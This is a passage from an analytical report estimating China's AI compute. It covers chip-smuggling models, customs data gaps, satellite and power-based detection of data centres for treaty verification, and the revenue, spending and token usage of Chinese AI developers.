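- It raised the ceiling on sales per vendor for April to July, when Washington was blocking even the weakened H20. The *Financial Times* reported that a single dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

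Epoch then scaled up the result because it thinks that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and that some buyers arrange their own imports.

The width of the range also depends on how closely vendors' sales move together, so Epoch modeled both market-wide variation shared by all vendors and differences between individual vendors. It estimates the resale side at about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

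Online advertisements suggest a similar order of magnitude. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese platforms and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for single processor cards. Listings that mentioned stock averaged about 1,200 processors for servers and 400 for cards, which implies around 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings are likely fake, and several brokers may be advertising the same chips.

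Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not much more expensive than legal ones in the United States. By December 2026, however, a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $3 million in China, more than twice the American price, according to The Star's *Nvidia servers hit US$3mil in China’s grey market as US closes loopholes* (2026). Either tighter enforcement or stronger demand would raise the price, so the price alone does not show whether fewer chips are getting through.

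### Combining the two sides

Every smuggled chip leaves the legal supply chain and reaches a user in China, so the diversion and resale calculations estimate the same quantity. Epoch averages the two estimates draw by draw, giving diversion more weight because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have long upper tails, and a very large draw from either one pulls the average up.

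Averaging also narrows the interval, raising its low end to 290,000, above the low end of either side (180,000 and 230,000). That is reasonable if the two sides' errors are independent, but they share five cases and rely on some of the same newspaper investigations. An analyst who suspected that one method was wrong would pick one side at random for each draw instead of averaging, which by a rough calculation gives an interval of about 200,000 to 1.9 million. Epoch says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, but its diversion side alone gives about a one in five chance that it is lower.

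### Three estimates from shared evidence

Epoch compared its medians with the two main earlier estimates, Grunewald and Fist's for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025.

| Estimate | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

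Over the two years, Epoch's count of chips is 23% higher than the other two combined, but its total in H100e is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's cumulative figure of 452,000. About half of the disagreement is therefore about which chip models were smuggled. Epoch thinks that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, then Nvidia's newest generation, and both the *Financial Times* investigation and the Supermicro indictment support a large Blackwell share.

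The similarity of the three estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because they share inputs. ChinaTalk projected Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure forward, and the resale side of Epoch's model uses Grunewald and Fist's ranges. All three also depend on much of the same reporting. The main new evidence in Epoch's model is its list of diversion cases.

Grunewald and Fist modelled smuggling through small dealers and through one to ten cloud companies acting as fronts, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. They assumed only a 20% chance that smugglers were using front companies as well as small dealers in 2024. If the allegation against Megaspeed is true, the company closely fits their description of a front, and its 50,000 missing chips equal more than a third of their median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024.

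### Customs records that do not match

Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. A shipment between two countries should appear as an export in one country's records and as an import in the other's. Comparing the two records is called "mirror statistics". Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

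Smuggling would explain why the gap runs in this direction. Malaysia has required permits for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, so a smuggler without one has to deceive Malaysian customs. The buyer has less reason to lie on the Chinese form, because the ban is American. Two seizures in 2026 show what the false declarations look like:

- In June, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers whose shipper had declared them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).
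- In October, the authorities intercepted $12.2 million of servers under the label of electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $17,700 per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 180,000 H100e. This one route would account for more than a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

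Mirror statistics seldom match even in honest trade, however. Importing countries generally record the country of origin, while exporting countries record the last known destination. If a factory in Malaysia assembles a server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore, who sends it on to China, Malaysia can accurately record an export to Singapore while China accurately records an import from Malaysia. Two customs services may also classify the same machine differently, one as a server and the other as computer parts, and an exporter's figures may leave out goods that pass through a free-trade zone. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and a shipment that leaves in December may arrive in January, but those differences are much too small to explain a sixfold gap.

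An analyst can test the innocent explanations for the gap. If Malaysia's recorded exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are high enough to make up the difference, rerouting may explain it. If the gap opened when the United States tightened its controls, and other Malaysian electronics show no such gap, smuggling becomes more likely. Even then, the $3.2 billion would not be an upper or lower bound on the value of chips smuggled through Malaysia, because some of the servers may contain no banned chips, and smugglers who mislabel a shipment at both ends leave no gap.

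Trade data from only one of the two countries are even weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, and asked whether Malaysia was building data centres or passing the hardware on. Malaysia was certainly building data centres, and people in the industry told Teoh that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Many chips with Chinese users therefore never had to leave Malaysia.

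### Contracts and shipping records

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, looked for individual purchases and shipments. In Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. They bought the chips as part of larger contracts, through companies without the proper credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China.

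At the Supermicro prices, $13.4 million is about 760 H100e, or roughly a thousandth of Epoch's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips that the documents mention by name. Its records are more useful for showing who receives the chips, which Epoch's totals don't show. C4ADS also examined Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, but that does not establish where the missing chips are.

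### What Nvidia has admitted

Nvidia used to respond to reports of smuggling by saying that it insisted on its customers and partners obeying export controls, and that illicit trade was a burden on its business. Its position changed in December 2026, when chief executive Jensen Huang admitted during 11 hours of questioning in Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said the company had not known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The indictments had already made smuggling hard to doubt, and Huang's admission does not narrow the range of estimates for how many chips were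 smuggled.

Manufacturers hold records that could narrow the estimate of how many chips have been smuggled. On 30 November the Taiwanese company Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers of servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). Grunewald and Fist had proposed collecting such data routinely. Under their draft rule, owners would report the serial numbers whenever more than 100 controlled chips changed location or ownership abroad within three months. They also suggested software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. Smugglers would not report honestly, but inspectors could pick registered chips at random and ask to see them. The share that owners could not produce would give analysts a measured rate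 of loss instead of a guess.

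## Can a large AI data centre be hidden?

AI chips use electricity whether they were imported legally or smuggled, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that the owner has to remove from the building. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI argued that large sites are discoverable because massive chillers are hard to hide. Looking for these sites therefore gives analysts a second way to estimate a rival's compute, without starting from customs records or smuggling cases.

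### From cooling equipment to compute

Epoch AI's public catalogue covers 96 AI data centres with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. Analysts usually first hear of a site from a news story, a company announcement or a social media post, and then look for it in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Images from successive months show when the land was cleared, the roofs finished and the fans installed, so analysts can date each increase in capacity.

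Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit removes, given its type, its size and the number and width of its fans. Two formulas then lead from the photograph to the chips:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water listed in a permit for the building converts to about 212 megawatts.

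Estimating a data centre's power from its visible cooling equipment can go wrong. Epoch first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips. Even when analysts identify the type of equipment correctly, the product specifications allow the true cooling capacity to be twice or half the model's estimate. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The model's estimates were closer than that wherever Epoch had a figure to compare them with, but Epoch also used those figures to tune the model, so this was an easy test.

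Documents can narrow the range of estimates for a data centre's power. Epoch has six estimates of the power each building can draw at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and they range only from 139 to 190 megawatts. American developers need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and many local governments put the applications online, where Chinese analysts can read them too. Analysts studying other countries often have fewer documents.

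### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest known in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, describe three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings on land where villages used to stand. The buildings in the North zone have few cooling towers, so they probably hold ordinary servers, which use far less power for their size than AI servers do. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have dense cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site's catalogue entry, supplies the rest of the calculation:

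1. The cooling equipment on the four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power.
2. About 76% of the server racks in the wider Horinger area are reportedly in use, which reduces the figure to 216 megawatts.
3. One of the four buildings was not yet running in November 2026. The other three have 170 megawatts.
4. Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales, with four months allowed for installation, suggest that these buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. That works out at 1.5 kilowatts per chip.
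5. Each 910C is worth about 0.76 H100e and the older chips are worth less, so the total is about 81,000 H100e.

The photographs don't show any chips, so the fourth step depends on sales estimates and on the assumption that Huawei filled each building with whatever chips it was selling at the time. Cooling equipment shows only what a building could support, and an owner might install more than it needs, for later expansion or as a decoy. Epoch's 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. A factor-of-two error in either direction in the cooling model alone would give nearly the same range, about 40,000 to 162,000. The top of Epoch's interval equals its central projection for the site in early 2028, so the uncertainty about the site's current capacity is as large as the growth Epoch expects over more than a year.

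There is better evidence that the buildings are running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite records one colour after another. There were cars outside one building by May 2026. Land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, so anyone watching the site had about twenty months' notice.

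SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by compute, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. After a broad search of China's main data centre hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If each of those two held 100,000 H100e, the three sites together would have about a sixth of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimated to be on Chinese soil. Most of China's compute must be in smaller sites or in places the search missed.

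Epoch AI estimates that its catalogue of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the catalogue leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and many smaller sites have attracted no attention.

### How detection weakens with size

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small an AI data centre has to be before outsiders can't find it. They work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, and wanted to know whether governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI development. They looked at how the visible equipment changes as a site shrinks.

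| Compute (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | Ordinary commercial buildings |

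A site with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building stands out. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so sites that use less power don't stand out in this way. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable if nobody is deliberately hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

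The estimate that 10 megawatts can power 10,000 H100e assumes the site uses Nvidia's H100 chips. At Horinger's rate of about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, a 10-megawatt site full of Huawei's Ascend chips would have only about 4,800 H100e. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, which uses newer Nvidia chips, the same site would have nearly 12,000. Smuggled Nvidia chips are easier to hide than Huawei's because they give off less heat for the same amount of computing.

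Electricity records can help where photographs fail, because AI data centres draw steady power day and night. But so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. An investigator looking for the smaller ones would also have to rule out a very large number of shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges. The records belong to the utility companies, and a rival state has no reason to let foreigners see them.

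### Software that searches the images

Analysts can't closely inspect every building in a country the size of China, so image-recognition software is an obvious tool for the search. In 2025, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier that predicts from satellite images whether a building is a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

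Four sites is a small sample, and a classifier that found half of all small data centres would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. What engineers know about cooling towers also supports a threshold near 10 megawatts, and is stronger evidence for it than the test alone. The perfect score for larger sites has a different weakness, because Clymer could only test the software on data centres that somebody had already identified, and none of those can have been well hidden.

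The usefulness of such software also depends on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a country has a million buildings of plausible size, 100 of which are AI data centres, and the software finds all 100 but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Analysts would then have about 10,100 buildings to check, of which 99% would be something else. That is still a hundredth of the original number, and checking for a second clue, such as a new substation, would remove many of the false alarms. People or other evidence would still be needed to establish what each flagged building is.

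### Deliberate concealment

All these figures are for owners who are not trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think that actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They acknowledge that their detection threshold comes from a single piece of public research, that their range for concealed sites is very uncertain, and that intelligence agencies may have methods they don't know about.

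Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, thought that even inspectors would struggle to find well-secured data centres that were underwater or otherwise hidden. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, asked whether a state could train a model on the seabed using the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. Cables can deliver the 150 to 200 megawatts required, and the sea provides the cooling. Repairs are the main problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and many of the faults in such clusters need someone to unplug a part or clean a connector. A rich state could install a great deal of spare equipment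 instead of making repairs, but this would take a lot of money and time.

Teague and colleagues found that an underwater site would be hard to detect once it was running, because in most coastal waters the heat would disperse before it reached the surface. Construction would be much more conspicuous, because it would require dozens of pressure vessels from a small number of shipyards, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables. But someone would have to be watching at the time, and a state might finish building before any monitoring began.

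They consider underground sites and data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings more likely than underwater ones, since technicians can walk in and repairs are far easier. Such sites may be easier to detect once they are running, but their construction attracts less attention. Both kinds still need power, chips and people. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that construction at Abilene takes about two years and a few thousand workers. A secret project of that size would require many people to keep quiet, and an informant could reveal it even if satellites didn't detect it.

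A state could also spread its chips over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommended tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will allow many data centres to work as one. They mention groups of about 5,000 chips. Suppose a state puts 100,000 H100e into twenty sites of 5,000, and foreign analysts have an independent 10% chance of finding each one. They have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one site, but on average they find only two, with a tenth of the compute. They would probably learn that a secret programme existed but badly underestimate its size.

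### What unexplained chips imply

A hidden data centre can't contain more chips than its owner could obtain, so chip counts limit how large it could be. Koopmanschap and Barten start with the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's data. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million that Epoch attributes to China as a whole. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. They treat that as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

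The bound of a million H100e is not very reassuring, since a data centre that size would be almost as large as Colossus 2. A hidden site could also exceed the bound, because a government with enough power over its companies could secretly move chips whose owners are known. But reaching it with unexplained chips alone would mean gathering nearly all of the world's unexplained chips in one place and supplying them with about a gigawatt of power. These chips are more likely to be scattered among small companies, universities, warehouses and dealers.

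How much a hidden cluster matters also changes over time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A secret site with 100,000 H100e would have 9% of the compute of today's largest data centre, but about 2% of the largest one fourteen months from now if that rate continues. A state that wanted to compete on size would have to keep building, and larger sites are easier to see. Better training methods, however, make small sites more useful.

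### Who uses the chips, and for what

Vapour above a cooling tower shows that the computers are busy, but not whether they are training a new model, answering customers' questions or doing work for the army. It also doesn't show who is using them. Most developers of frontier models rent their compute, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any particular site is often secret. The catalogue entry *Google Omaha* lists Google DeepMind as only a "speculative" user, even though the cooling estimate for that site closely matched the permit. Horinger probably serves many kinds of customer. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for both training and running large models, so even knowing the exact equipment would not reveal what Huawei uses it for.

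Intercepted network traffic is of limited help, because the heavy data transfers of training stay inside the building and the external traffic is modest and irregular.

The electricity supply provides more information. In a large training run, all the chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power consumption rises and falls with them. Chips that serve users handle requests that arrive at different moments, so their power use varies without a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter at the facility could detect the rhythm of training. That rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the paper uses a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

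Kimpson and colleagues' method recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the meter took at least two readings a second. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a site that only served users would set off about three false alarms a day. An inspector would therefore do better to wait for a longer record. The researchers also tried eight ways of disguising training. The most effective hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale experiments, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

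Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that a determined state would make it difficult to classify work by power consumption. The newer result is encouraging, but all its power readings came from a simulation. The method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so it would also flag other work with a similar cycle. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the good ones, might be harder to recognise, because the chips spend much of their time generating text, as they do when serving customers.

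The greatest obstacle for an intelligence service is connecting the meter to the building's power supply. An operator might allow this under a treaty. Without a treaty, someone would have to install the meter secretly at a guarded foreign site. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without the other side's cooperation.

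## What do spending, revenue, prices and usage reveal?

Most leading AI developers are companies, and companies publish accounts, advertise prices and publicize how many people use their products. Analysts can read these records without getting inside a guarded building. But companies produce them for investors and customers, and none directly measures what a model can do.

### Capital spending

Capital spending on AI, which covers chips, buildings and power equipment, helps to forecast capability because the equipment a company orders this year limits the models it can train next year. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, the American research firm Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies to double their AI capital spending to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026 and to spend $193 billion in 2027. Rhodium put data centre investment in the United States at around $800 billion for 2026,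 so China's spending would be about 17% of the American level.

China's share of new compute could be lower than that, because Chinese buyers get less compute for their money when they pay smugglers' prices. It could also be higher, because the Chinese total leaves out much of the compute that companies rent abroad. The foreign owner of the data centre records the capital spending, while the Chinese customer's rent is a running cost. The total can also miss chips that a company has paid for but not received. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, almost as much as its 59 billion yuan of capital spending.

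Low spending can also be a sign of scarcity. According to Rhodium, Tencent's capital spending fell in 2025 because the company had trouble getting AI chips. An analyst who saw only the total might have concluded that Tencent was losing interest in AI.

### Revenue

Revenue helps in estimating capability because customers will usually pay more for a better model, and the money can fund the next one. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese news summary of the study, 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, gives annualised figures for each company, which usually means a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

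| Company | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The six Chinese firms earn about $11 billion in total. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 and $30 billion a year later. If that revenue grew at a steady rate, the two companies passed $11 billion around May 2025, so the Chinese firms are about sixteen months behind in revenue. Most estimates put the gap between the two countries' models at three to nine months, which suggests that revenue overstates the American lead in capability.

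Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, which lets other companies earn revenue by selling access to the same models. In August 2026, Zhipu released the weights of its GLM 5.3 Flash model while offering the model at half price on the marketplace OpenRouter. Within twenty days, 26 competitors were offering it too, and Zhipu's share of the model's tokens there had fallen from 88% to 22%, while total use of the model had risen by 17%. Epoch estimated that only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. That figure is implausibly low for the whole market, because it would mean customers spend over $12 billion a year on DeepSeek's models. But even if the share were much higher, DeepSeek's revenue would be a poor measure of how widely its models are used.

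The figures also depend on what counts as AI revenue. Those for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models. Alibaba's wider category of AI-related products brought in $1.82 billion in one quarter, or $7.3 billion annualized, and including it would raise the Chinese share from about 10% to 15%. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China’s AI models really make money* describes Chinese developers earning money through cloud platforms, project contracts and computing use, which makes it hard to tell how much customers paid for the models themselves. The Decoder considers some American totals inflated because OpenAI gives 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, and Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google. Deducting Microsoft's share would change the Chinese firms' 10% by less than one percentage point.

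Even revenue is uncertain for companies that don't publish accounts. Rhodium estimated DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Epoch's figure, published less than three weeks later, was twice as high.

### Stock-market filings and fundraising

A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its costs. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, the first developers of large general-purpose models to do so, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). In the table, Zhipu's figures come from GMT8 Press's *New stock news* (2025) and Caixin Global (2025), and MiniMax's come from what it told investors. MiniMax's revenue is calculated from its research spending and the percentage of revenue it said that spending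 represented.

| Period | Zhipu revenue (million yuan) | Zhipu research and development (million yuan) | MiniMax revenue ($ million) | MiniMax research and development ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57.4 | 84.4 | 0 | 10.6 |
| 2023 | 124.5 | 528.9 | 3.5 | 70.0 |
| 2024 | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 30.5 | 189.0 |
| 2025, first six months (Zhipu) or nine months (MiniMax) | 191 | 1,594.7 | 53.4 | 180.3 |

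In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent more than eight yuan on research for every yuan of revenue. Caixin Global (2025) attributed the company's loss to development costs, especially computing. MiniMax said its operating expenses grew mainly because it bought more cloud services for training.

These figures can be used to estimate a rough ceiling on how much compute each company used for research. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Zhipu spent $227.5 million on research in the first half of 2025. If Zhipu had spent it all renting H100s at an assumed $2 an hour, it could have kept about 26,000 running for the six months. The same calculation gives MiniMax about 14,000 for the first nine months of the year. The real numbers were probably lower, since both companies also pay researchers out of these budgets. They could be higher if an investor or a local government provided compute at a discount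 or for free, because the accounts would then show only what the company paid.

Net losses are less useful than research spending for this purpose. MiniMax lost $512 million in those nine months, nearly three times its research costs. A start-up's loss can include a rise in the accounting value of its investors' preference shares, which involves no spending.

Fundraising is an earlier signal than spending, because a company usually raises money before it spends it. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025 and 179 billion yuan from private and public investors in the first eight months of 2026, according to Rhodium figures reported in 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The increase suggests larger training budgets, if the companies can find chips to buy or rent. Valuations are much weaker evidence. Moonshot's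 rose from about $4 billion to $50 billion in eight months, far more than its models improved. At the same date, investors valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annual revenue and OpenAI at 34 times, which reflects investors' hopes for each company and sentiment in two different markets.

Chinese analysts can read American companies' accounts in the same way. Investors expect Anthropic to list its shares, and its prospectus would give Beijing the same kind of cost details that Zhipu and MiniMax have published.

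### Chip rental prices

The hourly price of renting an AI chip shows how scarce compute is. If rents rise faster in China than elsewhere, Chinese developers probably want more chips than they can get. Analysts can also use rents to estimate how much compute a sum of money buys. In the calculation for Zhipu, a price of $4 an hour instead of $2 would have halved the estimate, to 13,000 chips.

An analyst can also compare rental prices with the price of the hardware. A smuggled server with eight B300 chips costs $3 million in China. An owner who rented it out continuously for four years would have to charge about $10.70 per chip-hour just to recover that price. If B300s were widely available in China for $5 an hour, either their owners would be losing money or many of the chips would have arrived by a cheaper route.

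Advertised chip rents are easy to misread, however. The price depends on the length of the contract and the quality of the network between the chips, and the average falls as chips age, even when new ones are unavailable. A data centre owned by a local government may rent out chips below cost to attract companies. Large developers negotiate long contracts in private, so the public price mostly reflects what small customers pay.

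### Official token counts

Token volumes measure how much text models read and write, so they are mainly evidence of use, although heavy use can also help developers improve their models by showing where they fail. China's National Data Administration counted about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026).

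The latest count is more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* takes this figure from a report by the state broadcaster CCTV and does not name the agency that did the counting. Speakers at a supercomputing conference in Beijing used the same number in November (李, 2026, *从1000亿到500万亿*). But data released that month at the state-backed World Internet Conference went only as far as March, when the count was 140 trillion (人民网, 2026, *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲*).

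If both counts are right, volume grew 1.4-fold in the first three months of the year and 3.6-fold in the next three. AI agents, which reread their instructions and earlier work at every step, could explain some of that acceleration, and a change in what officials count could explain the rest. Five hundred trillion tokens a day is about 350,000 for every person in China, or two to three novels' worth, so software must be producing and reading most of them. The head of the National Data Administration said in November that the agency would improve standards for metering and billing tokens (每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景 健全词元计量计费、质量测评等标准规范* (2026)), which suggests companies don't yet all count tokens the same way.

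### Shares on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, an online marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models from different companies, publishes how many tokens each model handles. In June 2026, Chinese models handled about 18 trillion tokens a week there, compared with about 5.5 trillion for American models. By 26 July, Chinese models had led for thirteen weeks in a row, and the five most used models were all Chinese, according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026).

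These figures show that many developers who could choose any model chose a Chinese one, which is some evidence of quality. But they come from a small and unusual part of the market. Traffic to Chinese and American models on OpenRouter totaled about 3.4 trillion tokens a day, less than 1% of the official Chinese count for the same month. Programmers looking for the cheapest adequate model need a marketplace like OpenRouter, but a bank with an OpenAI contract doesn't. Chinese models therefore had roughly three quarters of this traffic while their developers earned about a tenth as much as the two American leaders.

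### Why tokens are not comparable

A token from a small model takes much less computing than one from a large model. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) estimate that 16,000 Huawei chips could in theory process 24 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash model but only 6.9 trillion with V4 Pro. DeepSeek's founder reportedly mentioned that number of chips in a leaked investor meeting. Models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, and one model may write ten pages of reasoning to answer a question that another answers in a line.

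Allowing for downtime and uneven demand lowers the estimates to between 11 and 17 trillion tokens a day for a fleet that mainly runs Flash, and between 3.1 and 4.8 trillion for Pro. At those rates, China's 500 trillion tokens a day would take roughly 470,000 to 730,000 Huawei chips if most came from small models, and 1.7 to 2.6 million if most came from large ones. Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, and China also has many from Nvidia. The official count is therefore possible, but it is more plausible if most of the tokens come from small models.

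Free services increase the number of tokens a company processes without adding revenue. DeepSeek's chatbot has about 130 million monthly users, and ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million. Few users of such products pay. MiniMax's apps, for example, had 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and about 6% of them paid.

Cached text causes a further problem. When an agent repeatedly sends the same long document to a model, the provider can reuse stored calculations and charges much less for those tokens. Suppose a provider charges $0.02 per million cached tokens, $0.30 per million new input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens. If an agent's tokens are 90% cached, 8% new input and 2% output, they would cost an average of $0.06 per million. At the same prices, a chat service's tokens that are 20% cached, 50% new input and 30% output would cost an average of $0.45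 per million, more than seven times as much.

### From revenue to tokens

If an analyst knows a company's revenue and the average price of its tokens, they can estimate how many it sells:

tokens per day = annual revenue ÷ 365 ÷ price per token.

Annual revenue of $400 million is about $1.1 million a day, which would buy about 5.5 trillion tokens a day at an assumed average of $0.20 per million. That price is plausible for China. A Beijing resident told Xinhua that they pay about 60 yuan a month for a China Mobile service with an AI agent and 50 million tokens, or about $0.18 per million if the customer uses them all.

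| Average price per million tokens | Tokens per day at $400 million a year | Tokens per day at $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 21.9 trillion | 54.8 trillion |
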